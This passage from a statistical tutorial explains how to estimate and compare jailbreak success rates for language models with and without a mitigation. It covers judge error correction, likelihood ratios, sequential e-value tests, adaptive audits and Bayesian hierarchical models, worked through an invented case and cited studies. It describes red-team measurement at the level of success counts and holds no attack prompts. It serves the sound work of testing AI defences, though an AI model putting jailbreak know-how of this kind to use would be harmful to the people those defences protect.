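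No method can extract much information from a judge whose TPR and FPR are nearly equal. The variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate grows with 1/(TPR − FPR)², so halving the difference roughly quadruples the variance, and when the rates are equal, the formula divides by zero. If the rates are too close, testers need a better judge or human labels for the whole estimate.

A negative corrected rate means either that chance produced unusually few flags or that the FPR is wrong for the system being tested. With the HarmBench classifier's FPR of 0.16 from Gao's data, the judge should flag about 32 of 200 responses even if no attack succeeds. It would flag 20 or fewer only about 1% of the time, so that FPR almost certainly does not apply to the mitigated system in the invented case. Setting the negative rate to zero and reporting a 100% reduction would hide this problem. The remedy is to collect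 new labels for that system's responses.

Even after a valid correction, testers may be unable to distinguish the jailbreak success rate with the mitigation from zero. In the worked example with 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures per system, the corrected rate with the mitigation is 2.4%, with an upper limit of about 10.5%. This makes the 91% relative reduction too uncertain to quote alone, and the upper limit and the absolute reduction are more informative.

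## Weighing the evidence with likelihood ratios

A confidence interval shows how large the reduction might be. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly the results favour one hypothesis over another, such as "the mitigation works" over "the mitigation does nothing". It is the probability of the observed results under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second.

If each of n requests succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of exactly x successes comes from the binomial formula:

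C(n, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

The term C(n, x) does not depend on p, so it cancels in a ratio, as Cahusac (2024) notes in *Likelihood Ratio Test and the Evidential Approach for 2 × 2 Tables*. The likelihood ratio for a success rate of a over a success rate of b is therefore:

(a/b)^x × ((1 − a)/(1 − b))^(n − x)

To compare a jailbreak success rate of 10% with one of 30%, testers start from 1, divide by 3 for every success and multiply by 9/7 (about 1.29) for every failure. Five failures in a row give a ratio of 3.5 in favour of 10%, and a single success then lowers it to 1.2.

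*Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* (Choi, Blume and Dupont, 2015) uses ratios of 8 and 32 as reference levels and describes a ratio of about 7 as moderate evidence. The odds that a mitigation works also depend on how plausible that was before the test, so a ratio of 8 does not mean that the odds are 8 to 1. The ratios below assume that the judge's verdicts are correct.

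### No successes and two possible baselines

Suppose testers send 50 requests to a mitigated system and none succeeds. They want to compare the hypothesis that the mitigation blocks everything with the hypothesis that it has no effect. If it blocks everything, zero successes was certain. If it has no effect, requests succeed at the baseline rate, so the testers can't calculate the probability of zero successes without knowing that rate.

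With a baseline of 2%, all 50 requests would fail with probability 0.98^50, or 36%. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.36, or about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the perfect mitigation, which is very weak evidence. With a baseline of 30%, the probability is 0.7^50 and the ratio is about 56 million to 1, which is overwhelming evidence.

If the two baselines are equally likely, the ratio is only about 5.5, because testers have to average the probabilities of the result, not the ratios. The average of 36% and almost zero is 18%, and 1/0.18 is about 5.5. The high baseline contributes almost nothing to the average, so the low one almost entirely determines the ratio. Even if the 2% baseline had only a 1% chance of being right, the ratio would be about 275, far below 56 million.

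Further tests of the mitigated system do little to solve this problem. Another 50 failed jailbreak attempts would raise the ratio from 5.5 to 15. But if testers sent 20 requests to the unmitigated system and 6 succeeded, that result would favour a baseline of 30% over 2% by about 100,000 to 1 and raise the ratio for the mitigation from 5.5 to about 280,000. A small baseline test can be far more informative than a large extension of the mitigated one, because it can rule out the low baselines under which "no effect" explains the failed attempts.

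### Plugging in the estimated baseline

In practice the baseline could be anything from 0% to 100%. Statisticians call it a nuisance parameter, a quantity they need for the calculation but aren't trying to learn about.

The simplest treatment is to plug in the estimate. In the invented case, 6 of 20 requests succeed without the mitigation and 20 of 200 with it. If testers take the baseline to be exactly 30%, the likelihood ratio for a mitigated rate of 10% over one of 30% is:

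(0.1/0.3)^20 × (0.9/0.7)^180 ≈ 13 billion

This figure is correct for comparing a mitigated rate of 10% with one of 30%. It is misleading as evidence that the mitigation works, because a useless mitigation would leave the rate at the true baseline, which may not be 30%. The calculation ignores the uncertainty that comes from having only 20 baseline requests.

The next table considers the hypothesis that both systems have the same success rate. The second column gives the likelihood ratio for 10% over that shared rate, based on the mitigated test. The third gives the likelihood ratio for 30% over the shared rate, based on the baseline test. The last column multiplies the two to give the likelihood ratio for "30% without the mitigation and 10% with it" over "the same rate on both".

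| Common rate under "no effect" | Ratio from the 200 mitigated requests | Ratio from the 20 baseline requests | Both tests together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 22 | 22 |
| 12% | 1.5 | 9.9 | 15 |
| 15% | 8.8 | 4.2 | 37 |
| 20% | 1,540 | 1.8 | 2,700 |
| 30% | 13 billion | 1.0 | 13 billion |

If the success rate is 12% both with and without the mitigation, the mitigated results are unremarkable. The baseline result is unlikely but not extraordinary, with 6 of the 20 requests succeeding when testers should have expected two or three.

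### Maximising over the unknown rates

A fairer comparison evaluates each hypothesis at the rates that best fit the data. These are 30% and 10% if the rates differ, or the pooled rate of 11.8% (26 successes in 220 requests) if they are the same. This method is called profile likelihood, and it replaces a nuisance parameter with its best-fitting value under each hypothesis.

Cahusac gives a convenient formula for the logarithm of the resulting ratio. For each of the four counts (successes and failures on each system), testers calculate the count expected at the pooled rate, then add up:

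observed × ln(observed/expected)

The observed counts are 6, 14, 20 and 180, and the expected counts are about 2.4, 17.6, 23.6 and 176.4. The sum is 2.69, so the likelihood ratio is e^2.69, or about 15 to 1. Twice the sum is 5.4. If the mitigation has no effect, this quantity approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, and the probability of a result at least this extreme (the p-value) is about 0.02.

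The ratio falls from 13 billion to 15 entirely because the method accounts for uncertainty in the baseline. If testers had sent 200 requests to the unmitigated system and 60 had succeeded, the ratio would be about 430,000. The method also gives sensible answers when no mitigated request succeeds. With 50 requests to each system and no successes with the mitigation, the ratio is about 124,000 if 15 baseline requests succeeded, but only 2 if one did.

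The ratio of 15 still somewhat overstates the evidence for the mitigation, because testers chose the rates of 30% and 10% after seeing the results, and any other pair would give a lower ratio against the pooled rate. A ratio maximised in this way can't fall below 1, so it can never count as evidence for "no effect". The chi-squared approximation also becomes less reliable at low success rates. Cahusac simulated pairs of groups of 100 with the same true rate. When that rate was below 8%, as it is for many mitigated systems, the likelihood ratio test produced more false positives than the ordinary chi-squared test.

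### Conditioning on the total number of successes

Testers can also remove the baseline from the calculation by using Fisher's exact test. In the invented case, 26 of 220 requests succeeded. If the mitigation has no effect, those 26 are a random selection from the 220, whatever the common success rate is. The unmitigated system received 20 of the requests, so testers would expect it to have about 2.4 of the successes. It had 6, and the probability of 6 or more is 1.9% if the mitigation has no effect.

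If the mitigation has an effect, the division of the 26 successes depends only on the odds ratio, so testers can calculate how probable the observed division is under each odds ratio and compare the results. The best-supported odds ratio is about 0.26. The observed division is about 14.5 times as probable under that value as under an odds ratio of 1, which means no effect, so the likelihood ratio is about 14.5. All odds ratios from 0.09 to 0.84 have at least 1/8 of the support of the best one. This range excludes 1, but a cutoff of 1/32 would include it.

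Critics of conditioning have objected that it discards some information about the effect, which is contained in the total number of successes. Choi and colleagues plotted the discarded part of the likelihood for tables of various sizes and found that it contained very little information. When the groups were the same size, it did not show whether the effect was positive or negative. Conditioning loses slightly more when the groups are unequal, as in the invented case, but the conditional ratio of 14.5 is still close to the maximised ratio of 15.

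Conditioning affects p-values much more than likelihood ratios. Choi and colleagues give an example with one success out of 10 in one group and five out of 10 in the other. Two groups of 10 have 121 possible results, but conditioning on the total of six successes leaves only seven. A p-value adds up the probabilities of possible results, so it changes in large jumps when there are few of them. The p-value in their example ranges from 0.049 to 0.143, depending on the test.

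Jailbreak studies often use Pearson's chi-squared test. For example, *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of defences that screen prompts, uses it to compare success rates and treats the prompts as independent. In the invented case, this test gives a p-value of 0.008, less than half that of the exact test or the likelihood ratio test. However, a common rule is to avoid it when any expected count is below 5, and the expected number of baseline successes here is 2.4. When the baseline test is small, a standard method can therefore make the evidence look stronger than it is.

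The remaining treatment averages over a prior distribution for the baseline, as in the example with two equally likely values. The resulting ratio is a Bayes factor, which the next section calculates for the invented case.

| Treatment of the baseline | What the ratio compares | Ratio in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Plug in the estimate | A mitigated rate of 10% with one of exactly 30% | 13 billion |
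| Maximise | The best-fitting pair of rates with the best-fitting common rate | 15 |
| Condition on 26 successes | The best-fitting odds ratio with an odds ratio of 1 | 14.5 |

### What stopping early does to p-values

The p-values above assume that testers fixed the number of requests in advance, which red teamers rarely do. They may stop when they find a jailbreak that works, or continue because the last few attempts looked promising. A developer may add requests until the reduction becomes statistically significant.

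When a mitigation is useless, a 5% significance test should find an effect at most 5% of the time. If testers look at the p-value five times during the test, at even intervals, and stop as soon as it falls below 0.05, this error rate rises to about 14%. With ten looks it is about 19%. If they can check after every request and continue indefinitely, they are certain to find a "significant" effect eventually.

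The practice is also common in psychology. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (Turner, Ly and Grünwald, 2021) cites a survey in which more than 55% of psychologists admitted to adding data until the results looked good. The paper's simulations confirm that Fisher's exact test loses its guaranteed error rate under optional stopping, even though it is exact for a fixed sample.

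### Wald's sequential test and e-values

Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that lets testers stop early. They choose two jailbreak success rates to compare and update the likelihood ratio after each request. They stop when the ratio passes an upper limit, which favours one rate, or a lower limit, which favours the other.

Suppose evaluators test a jailbreak success rate of 10% against one of 30% on the mitigated system, and stop in favour of 10% when the likelihood ratio reaches 20. The ratio starts at 1, and after each request they divide it by 3 if the jailbreak succeeds or multiply it by 9/7 if it fails. If the true rate is 30%, the average multiplier is 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.7 × 9/7 = 1, so the expected ratio stays at 1. The probability that the ratio ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the test continues. If the true rate is 10%, the ratio reaches 20 after about 27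 requests on average.

E-values extend this property beyond simple likelihood ratios. An e-value is a non-negative number that testers calculate from the results, using a rule that gives an average of at most 1 if the null hypothesis (here, "no effect") is true. It is like the money a gambler has after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes a profit on average. So if the gambler turns $1 into $20, either the null hypothesis is false or the gambler was very lucky.

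An e-process is a running series of e-values that remains valid whenever testers stop. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) sets out the guarantee, called Ville's inequality, that an e-process has at most a 1 in c chance of ever reaching c if the null hypothesis is true. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) notes that testers can multiply e-values from independent experiments, or average them even if the experiments are related, and still have a valid e-value. Neither method works for p-values. Two red teams that test the same mitigation independently could therefore multiply their e-values.

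Some likelihood ratios, such as the maximised ratio, are not e-values. Suppose testers send one request to each system and both have a true success rate of 50%. The maximised ratio is 1 if the results match and 4 if they differ, so its average is 2.5 even though the mitigation has no effect. Testers who kept checking a maximised ratio and stopped when it reached 20 would have the same problem as those who kept checking a p-value.

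A Bayes factor can also fail. Polson and colleagues explain that its average is 1 if the baseline is drawn at random from the prior, but not necessarily for each possible baseline. In the example with 50 requests, the averaged ratio is 5.5 if every request fails and zero if any succeeds. With a baseline of 2% and a useless mitigation, every request fails 36% of the time, so the average value is 2, not 1. Only the lower ratio, 2.7, is valid for both baselines. If the baseline could be as low as zero, the valid ratio would be 1, and no number of failures on the mitigated system alone would be evidence that the mitigation works.

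### Adaptive audits against a fixed standard

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use e-processes for tests in which the auditor chooses each case after seeing earlier results. They note that such audits often include only 10 to 50 cases. Because the auditor looks for weak points, the results can't show the system's average performance. The researchers therefore test for a "failure mode", a group of inputs that makes up at least a stated share of all inputs and on which performance falls below a threshold q.

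Their method tests two opposing null hypotheses. One is that the system has no failure mode, and rejecting it means the system fails the audit. The other is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a set budget of cases, and rejecting it means the system passes. The basic e-process is Wald's likelihood ratio, which compares a performance somewhat below q with q. A more flexible version estimates the failure rate from earlier cases, and another allows for a period when the auditor is still learning where to look.

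In one experiment, the researchers simulated a system's accuracy on 448 hard science questions, with q at 85% and chemistry as the weak subject. An automated auditor retrained a small model after every answer to predict where the system would fail. They ran each setting 100 times, with up to 250 questions per run. The e-process that combined both refinements detected failure modes most often. An ideal auditor that already knew the weak area needed only about 15 to 25 questions. When there was no failure mode, none of the methods wrongly reported one.

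The other experiment audited a language model that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. Its agreement with human annotators was 88% overall but ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. Over 40 runs with a threshold of 83%, the same e-process again performed best among the methods that were not given the weak categories in advance. The auditor learned to sample those categories more often.

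Weaker auditors, which followed sampling plans fixed in advance, often passed systems that had failure modes. Their statistics were correct, because the systems had passed those audits, but a pass was poor evidence of safety. The researchers also prove that no valid test can declare a pass before the auditor has used up the budget, except at a rate no higher than the test's permitted error rate. A red team that finds nothing in its first few attempts therefore can't stop early and certify the system.

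Neither experiment involved jailbreaks, but the method would suit a claim such as "attacks succeed on less than 10% of requests in every major category". The auditor chooses the threshold as a standard, so no baseline is needed. Zhou and colleagues suggest trying several thresholds if prior knowledge does not settle the choice.

Rejecting an estimated baseline does not prove that a mitigation works, because the test can correctly reject the estimate when the true baseline is lower. In the Wald test of 10% against 30%, if the true rate is 12% both with and without the mitigation, the ratio will tend to grow and will reach 20 after roughly 35 requests on average, although the mitigation does nothing. The ratio also tends to grow for any other shared rate below about 19%.

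### Sequential tests with an unknown baseline

To show that a mitigation lowers the success rate, a sequential test needs new results from the systems with and without the mitigation, and its null hypothesis must cover every success rate the two systems could share. Turner and colleagues constructed an e-value that meets these requirements. Testers send a fixed number of requests to each system in each block, and they guess both success rates before the block begins.

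For example, suppose each block has one request per system, and testers guess that jailbreaks succeed 30% of the time without the mitigation and 10% of the time with it. The average of the guesses is 20%. For each result, testers divide its probability under the guess for that system by its probability at a 20% success rate. A success on the unmitigated system gives 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, and a failure on the mitigated system gives 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. They multiply the two numbers to get the factor for the pair, about 1.69.

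| Without the mitigation | With the mitigation | Factor for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Failure | 1.69 |
| Failure | Failure | 0.98 |
| Success | Success | 0.75 |
| Failure | Success | 0.44 |

If both systems have the same success rate p, the average multiplier is 0.875 + 0.625p for the unmitigated system and 1.125 − 0.625p for the mitigated one. These add up to 2, so their product is at most 1. The test is therefore valid whatever p is, and testers don't need to know it. The argument applies to each pair separately, so p can vary between pairs. This lets testers send the same request to both systems and use earlier results to choose the next request.

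Bad guesses make the test slower but do not raise its error rate. Testers can therefore safely use a published baseline or an old internal estimate as a guess, but not to define "no effect". They can also update their guesses using data from completed blocks. In simulations by Turner and colleagues, the test with early stopping used, on average, about as many observations as testers must plan for with Fisher's exact test, and fewer when the researchers had correctly specified the effect size in advance.

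Testing still takes more requests when the baseline is unknown. If the true rates are 30% and 10%, the paired test needs about 50 pairs on average, or 100 requests, to reach 20, while Wald's test with a known baseline needs about 27 requests. Wald also proposed a test for two unknown rates, which counts only the pairs with different results, much as McNemar's test does. Turner and colleagues found that it needed more data than their own test, especially for large effects.

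For the invented case, each block could contain one baseline request and ten mitigated ones. If testers had guessed rates of 30% and 10% in advance, the final e-value would be 14.7, the same as the maximised ratio, because the guesses match the observed rates. This final value is below 20, so it would not justify rejecting "no effect" at the 5% level in a test that could have stopped at any time. It corresponds to a p-value of 1/14.7, or about 0.07, which is larger than the fixed-sample p-value of 0.02 because it allows for early stopping.

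Turner and colleagues applied their method to a Swedish trial of when to induce labour, which resembles a mitigation test with a very low baseline. Doctors stopped the trial after six stillbirths among 1,379 women in the later-induction group and none among 1,381 in the other. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.015, but only on the false assumption that the sample size was fixed. Turner's team did not have the order of events, so they simulated 1,000 possible orders. When they used earlier studies to set both the expected rate in one group and the smallest difference of interest, the e-value reached 20 before the sixth stillbirth in every simulation. An earlier Bayesian analysis found much weaker evidence, with Bayes factors between 1 and 5.4 depending on the prior.

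Testers can estimate the size of the reduction with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals calculated during the test with, for example, a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (2022) extends the two-group method to differences between rates, ratios of rates and odds ratios. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, developed confidence sequences for a single model's average score on a fixed set of questions. They found that choosing the next question at random sometimes worked better than the methods they tried for choosing the most informative one.

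These guarantees cover only errors due to chance. If the judge's mistakes or the choice of attacks make a useless mitigation look effective, a longer test will increase the e-value and make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

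## Comparing the rates with Bayesian models

Unlike a p-value or a likelihood ratio, a Bayesian model gives the probability that a mitigation works. However, it requires testers to state how plausible they found each possible jailbreak success rate before the test.

### The Beta-binomial model

The usual prior for a success rate p is a Beta distribution, the family used earlier to describe requests of unequal difficulty. Its density is proportional to:

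p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

If a and b are both 1, the prior is uniform, so every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. The binomial probability of x successes in n requests is proportional to p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x). Multiplying the two gives another Beta distribution, the posterior:

Beta(a + x, b + n − x)

Testers therefore add the successes to a and the failures to b. In the invented case, 6 successes and 14 failures turn a uniform prior for the baseline rate into Beta(7, 15), which has a mean of 32% and a 95% credible interval of 15% to 52%. For the mitigated rate, 20 successes and 180 failures give Beta(21, 181), with a mean of 10% and an interval of 7% to 15%. If the model and prior are right, a 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate. Many people mistakenly interpret confidence intervals this way.

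Bowyer and colleagues recommend comparing the systems by drawing thousands of random pairs, with one rate from each system's posterior. The mitigated rate is lower in about 99% of pairs and no more than half the baseline rate in about 85%. Under the uniform priors, these probabilities were 50% and 25%. The 95% credible interval for the absolute reduction is about 4 to 42 percentage points, almost the same as the hybrid score interval.

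Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 proof that Fisher's exact test matches this model with extremely pessimistic priors, here Beta(0, 1) for the baseline rate and Beta(1, 0) for the mitigated rate. These priors assume that almost no jailbreaks succeed without the mitigation and almost all succeed with it. The test's p-value of 1.9% is the probability, under those priors, that the mitigation fails to lower the rate. With uniform priors, that probability is about 0.6%.

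### Testing whether there is any effect

Two independent uniform priors assign zero probability to the rates being exactly equal, so the 99% leaves out the hypothesis that the mitigation does nothing. A Bayes factor includes that hypothesis and averages over the priors for the unknown rates.

If the rates differ and have uniform priors, every count from 0 to 20 is equally likely on the unmitigated system, and every count from 0 to 200 on the mitigated one. The observed counts of 6 and 20 then have a probability of 1/21 × 1/201, or 1 in 4,221. If the systems share one rate with a uniform prior, every total from 0 to 220 is equally likely, so a total of 26 has a probability of 1/221. Given that total, the chance that 6 of the successes come from the 20 requests to the unmitigated system is 1.47%, so the observed counts have a probability of about 1 in 15,000. The Bayes factor is the ratio of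 the two probabilities, about 3.6 in favour of different rates. It is lower than the maximised ratio of 15 because it averages over all pairs of rates, including many that fit the results badly.

A Bayes factor of 3.6 is modest evidence that the mitigation has any effect. The 99% assumes that it has one and gives the probability that the mitigated rate is the lower one, so it is not as close to proof as it sounds. If testers gave "no effect" a 50% probability before the test, the Bayes factor lowers it to 22%. The other 78% is the probability that the rates differ, almost certainly with the mitigated rate lower. Someone who is sure that the mitigation has some effect, however small, can use the 99%, but someone who thinks it may do nothing should use the 78%. The 85% concerns the size of the effect and also assumes that the rates are not exactly equal.

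Testers can't work out the Bayes factor from a p-value. *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (2026) plotted both for 39 published comparisons of two proportions and found no clear relationship.

### Priors for the baseline

With only 20 baseline requests, the prior for the baseline rate strongly affects the result. With a uniform prior, the estimate depends mostly on the test results, but the prior treats baselines of 15% and 95% as equally plausible, which few testers would believe about a refusal-trained model. A sceptical prior favours low baselines, which leave fewer successful jailbreaks for the mitigation to prevent. For example, Beta(2, 18) has a mean of 10% and carries about as much weight as the 20 baseline requests.

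Testers may also have results from an earlier model or a published study. A power prior includes these at reduced weight. It raises the likelihood of the old results to a power a₀ between 0, which ignores them, and 1, which counts each old request as fully as a new one. If x₀ of n₀ old requests succeeded, and the starting prior was uniform, the power prior is:

Beta(1 + a₀x₀, 1 + a₀(n₀ − x₀))

The prior carries about as much information as a₀ × n₀ requests. Suppose that in the invented case, 24 of 200 requests (12%) succeeded on an earlier version of the model. The table shows the results of combining several priors for the unmitigated rate with the new result of 6 successes in 20 requests. The prior for the mitigated rate is uniform throughout.

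| Prior for the baseline | Posterior for the baseline | Posterior mean | Probability of any reduction | Probability that the rate at least halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Beta(7, 15) | 32% | 99% | 85% |
| Sceptical, Beta(2, 18) | Beta(8, 32) | 20% | 94% | 45% |
| Earlier model, a₀ = 0.1 | Beta(9.4, 32.6) | 22% | 97% | 57% |
| Earlier model, a₀ = 0.25 | Beta(13, 59) | 18% | 95% | 33% |
| Earlier model, a₀ = 1 | Beta(31, 191) | 14% | 87% | 7% |

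The earlier model's results hardly change the conclusion about whether the mitigation helps, but giving them full weight reverses the conclusion about whether it halves the rate. Testers should check whether the old and new results are compatible before combining them. If the baseline were still 12%, 6 or more successes in 20 attempts would occur less than 3% of the time, so the earlier model is probably a poor guide to the current baseline.

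*The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) notes that how much to borrow has been an open question since statisticians introduced the power prior. One approach is to give a₀ its own prior and estimate it from the data. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, 2023) proves for a broad class of models that, as the data grow, the estimated weight shrinks to zero if the old and new results differ at all. It also proves that the weight doesn't rise to 1 even when they agree perfectly, which *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) had already shown for simpler models. The method therefore tends to give old data too little weight. That is usually the safer error, but it wastes information when the old and new systems are alike.

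A mixture of priors is easier to explain. Suppose testers give half the weight to a prior that uses the earlier results in full and half to a uniform prior. The new result has a probability of 2.5% under the first prior and 4.8% under the second, so the weight on the first falls from 50% to 35%. The probability that the mitigation at least halves the rate is then 58%. In *From priors to performance*, Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026) describe a version that first combines several earlier studies. They warn that borrowing from conflicting data can bias the estimate and produce too many false positives.

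*Same Model, Different Weakness* offers some idea of how much weight to give an earlier model. In this study, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) tested four models that accept text and images on the same 363 attack scenarios that two of the researchers had used on the models' predecessors.

| Developer | Success rate on the earlier model, in English | Success rate on its successor, in English |
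|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 62.4% | 50.5% |
| Alibaba | 38.6% | 31.2% |
| OpenAI | 19.2% | 18.1% |
| Anthropic | 10.7% | 11.3% |

The paper reports different changes because it compares the earlier English results with an average of the new English and Spanish ones. For three of the four developers, the new model's success rate in English was closer to its predecessor's than to that of any other earlier model. The exception was Mistral, whose new model was as close to Alibaba's earlier model as to its own predecessor. The typical change between generations was about 0.3 on the log-odds scale. If that is representative, a 12% success rate on an earlier model is worth at most about 100 new requests, no matter how many tests were used to measure it, and the 200 requests in the example should be given a weight of about a third. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from four pairs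 of models. Three of the four rates fell, so a baseline taken from an older model is more likely to be too high, which would make the mitigation's reduction look larger than it is.

### Linking the two rates

The calculations so far use independent priors, so learning one rate doesn't change the estimate of the other. This is often unrealistic, since the two systems are the same model with and without one safeguard. Suppose testers learn that the baseline rate is 3%. They should expect a mitigated rate near or below 3%, but an independent uniform prior still gives a 97% probability that the mitigation makes jailbreaks succeed more often.

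This assumption can distort Bayes factors badly when success rates are low. *A Puzzle of Proportions* (Dablander, Huth and colleagues, 2021) compares independent uniform priors with an alternative that puts one prior on the average log odds and another on the log odds ratio. When no one in either of two groups of 100 has the outcome, the independent priors give a Bayes factor of 51 in favour of equal rates, and the alternative gives 1.4. In a jailbreak test, 100 failed attacks on each system would provide almost no evidence about whether the mitigation works, so 1.4 is much more sensible.

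The two methods can favour opposite conclusions. In a large trial of aspirin, 26 of 11,034 people on a placebo had a fatal heart attack, compared with 10 of 11,037 on aspirin. With the independent priors, the data favoured "no effect" by 20 to 1, whereas with the alternative they favoured an effect by 5 to 1. Under the independent priors, any effect was likely to be tens of percentage points, so the small difference observed fitted "no effect" better. Dablander and colleagues traced the disagreement mainly to the log-odds scale, on which a fall from 10% to 5% is a much larger change than one from 55% to 50%. They recommend the alternative as the default for Bayes factors. In the trials they reanalysed, most of which were large, the two methods gave very similar posterior distributions.

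For a mitigation, a convenient version puts one prior on the baseline and another on the log odds ratio, δ:

log odds of the mitigated rate = log odds of the baseline rate + δ

A normal prior for δ with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 puts 95% of its probability on odds ratios between 0.14 and 7. A sceptical prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 narrows that range to 0.38 to 2.7. The table shows the results of applying both priors to the invented case, with a uniform prior for the baseline.

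| Prior for the effect | Mean of the baseline rate | Probability of any reduction | Probability that the rate at least halves | Bayes factor against equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform rates | 32% | 99% | 85% | 3.6 |
| δ with standard deviation 1 | 27% | 99% | 72% | 6.4 |
| δ with standard deviation 0.5 | 20% | 95% | 32% | 3.3 |

Linking the rates lowers the estimated baseline, because the 200 mitigated requests now provide some information about it. With a standard deviation of 1, the evidence for an effect becomes stronger, since moderate differences like the one observed are more probable under the linked model. The estimated effect probably becomes smaller, because the model attributes part of the gap between 30% and 10% to chance.

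### Adding the judge's errors

A joint model can also account for the judge's mistakes by giving its true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) their own priors. The formula behind the Rogan–Gladen correction gives the measured rate from these two rates and the true success rate. The model weights each combination of the three by how well it predicts the observed counts.

Suppose people have labelled 100 successes and 100 failures from each system in the invented case, and the judge flagged 90 of the successes and 8 of the failures. With uniform priors, these labels give Beta(91, 11) for the TPR and Beta(9, 93) for the FPR. The posterior median is then about 28% for the baseline rate (95% interval 6% to 54%) and about 4% for the mitigated rate (95% interval 0.2% to 11%). The probability of any reduction falls slightly, to about 98%. The probability that the mitigation at least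 halves the rate rises from 85% to about 94%, because many of the 20 successes on the mitigated system are probably false positives. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen formula, the model never produces a negative rate.

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) uses a joint model for several judges that label the same items. The model treats each item's true label as unknown and averages over the possibilities. It gives automated judges flat priors for accuracy on positive and negative items. When it includes human judges, it gives them priors that favor high accuracy.

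The model still needs some human labels or a strong prior on the judge's error rates. With flat priors and no labels, the same verdicts could come from a strict judge scoring many successful jailbreaks or a lenient judge scoring few.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the labels in a hypothesis test that adjusts the threshold instead of the measured rate. To show that the true rate is below 5% when the TPR is 0.90 and the FPR is 0.08, testers need a measured rate clearly below 0.08 + 0.82 × 0.05, or 12.1%. They also have to allow for uncertainty in the estimated TPR and FPR.

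### Sharing information between requests and attacks

Many jailbreak tests cover several attack types with only a few requests each. Separate estimates for each type are very noisy, while a single pooled rate hides real differences between types. A hierarchical model uses partial pooling, which is a compromise between the two. It treats the rates for the different types as draws from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from all the results, and pulls each type's estimate towards the common average.

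For example, suppose the common distribution for the mitigated system is Beta(2, 18), which has a mean of 10%. If none of ten requests succeeds with one attack type, the estimate is 2/30, or about 7%, rather than zero. If four of ten succeed with another, the estimate is 6/30, or 20%, rather than 40%. The model pulls the estimates together less when the true success rates differ more between attack types.

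*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, provides a general framework and software for such models. The log odds of success are a sum of effects for the system, the subject area, the task and anything else testers want to include. Each group of effects has its own distribution, whose spread the model estimates. Testers could add an effect for the mitigation and let it vary by attack type. Luettgau and colleagues say the framework is reliable even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

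In an example that measures capability rather than jailbreaks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The simple average over all the questions is 78%, mainly because most of them were reasoning questions. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance is midway between the two subjects' scores. Similarly, a raw average over jailbreak attempts mostly reflects the attack types that testers ran most often.

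The other example used 11,650 results from tasks that require web searches and several steps of reasoning. Most tasks either succeeded every time or failed every time. A Beta-binomial model, which lets each result have its own success probability, predicted the data better than an ordinary binomial model. Repeated jailbreak attempts on requests that vary in difficulty will probably show the same pattern.

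In *HiBayES*, Luettgau and colleagues suggest treating two systems as equivalent if the narrower credible interval lies entirely inside the wider one, which is risky when the baseline sample is small. Suppose 3 of 20 baseline requests had succeeded instead of 6. The baseline interval would run from 5% to 36% and contain the mitigated interval of 7% to 15%. Testers following the rule would conclude that the mitigation was useless, although the data would still be consistent with a baseline rate of 30%. To claim equivalence, testers need to show that the difference between the two rates is small.

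Requests can also form groups that nobody has labelled, such as slight variations on one idea. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) address this in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*. They group prompts by similarity of meaning, treat the number of groups as unknown and estimate one success rate for each group. On four collections of attacks, run 25 times on two small models, they found that the usual methods overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If the factor were 2 in the invented case, the baseline test would give only as much information as 3 successes in 10 independent requests, and its credible interval would widen from 15–52% to 11–61%.

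Their method also reduced prediction errors by 4% to 73%. However, it gives every group equal weight, so a group with one prompt counts as much as a group with fifty. For one attack collection, this lowered the estimated success rate from 31% to about 26%. The reported interval was also narrower (24% to 28% instead of 22% to 40%) because it describes the average over the groups in the collection and leaves out uncertainty about other kinds of attack.

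Ford and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model with separate effects for each scenario and each human rater. The scenario mattered more than the choice of model, and scenario effects on the log odds of success had a standard deviation of 1.74. An attack that succeeds 15% of the time on a typical scenario would succeed about half the time on a scenario one standard deviation more vulnerable, and 3% of the time on a scenario one standard deviation less vulnerable. When scenarios differ this much, sending different requests to the mitigated and unmitigated systems adds a lot of noise to the comparison.

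### The most vulnerable request

The average jailbreak success rate can fall while some requests remain easy to jailbreak. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) models each request separately to estimate the lowest refusal rate among them. With a uniform prior, a harmful request that the model refuses in none of 50 attempts has a 64% probability of a true refusal rate below 2%. The paper draws a rate for each request from its posterior, keeps the lowest, and repeats this thousands of times to obtain a posterior distribution for the worst case.

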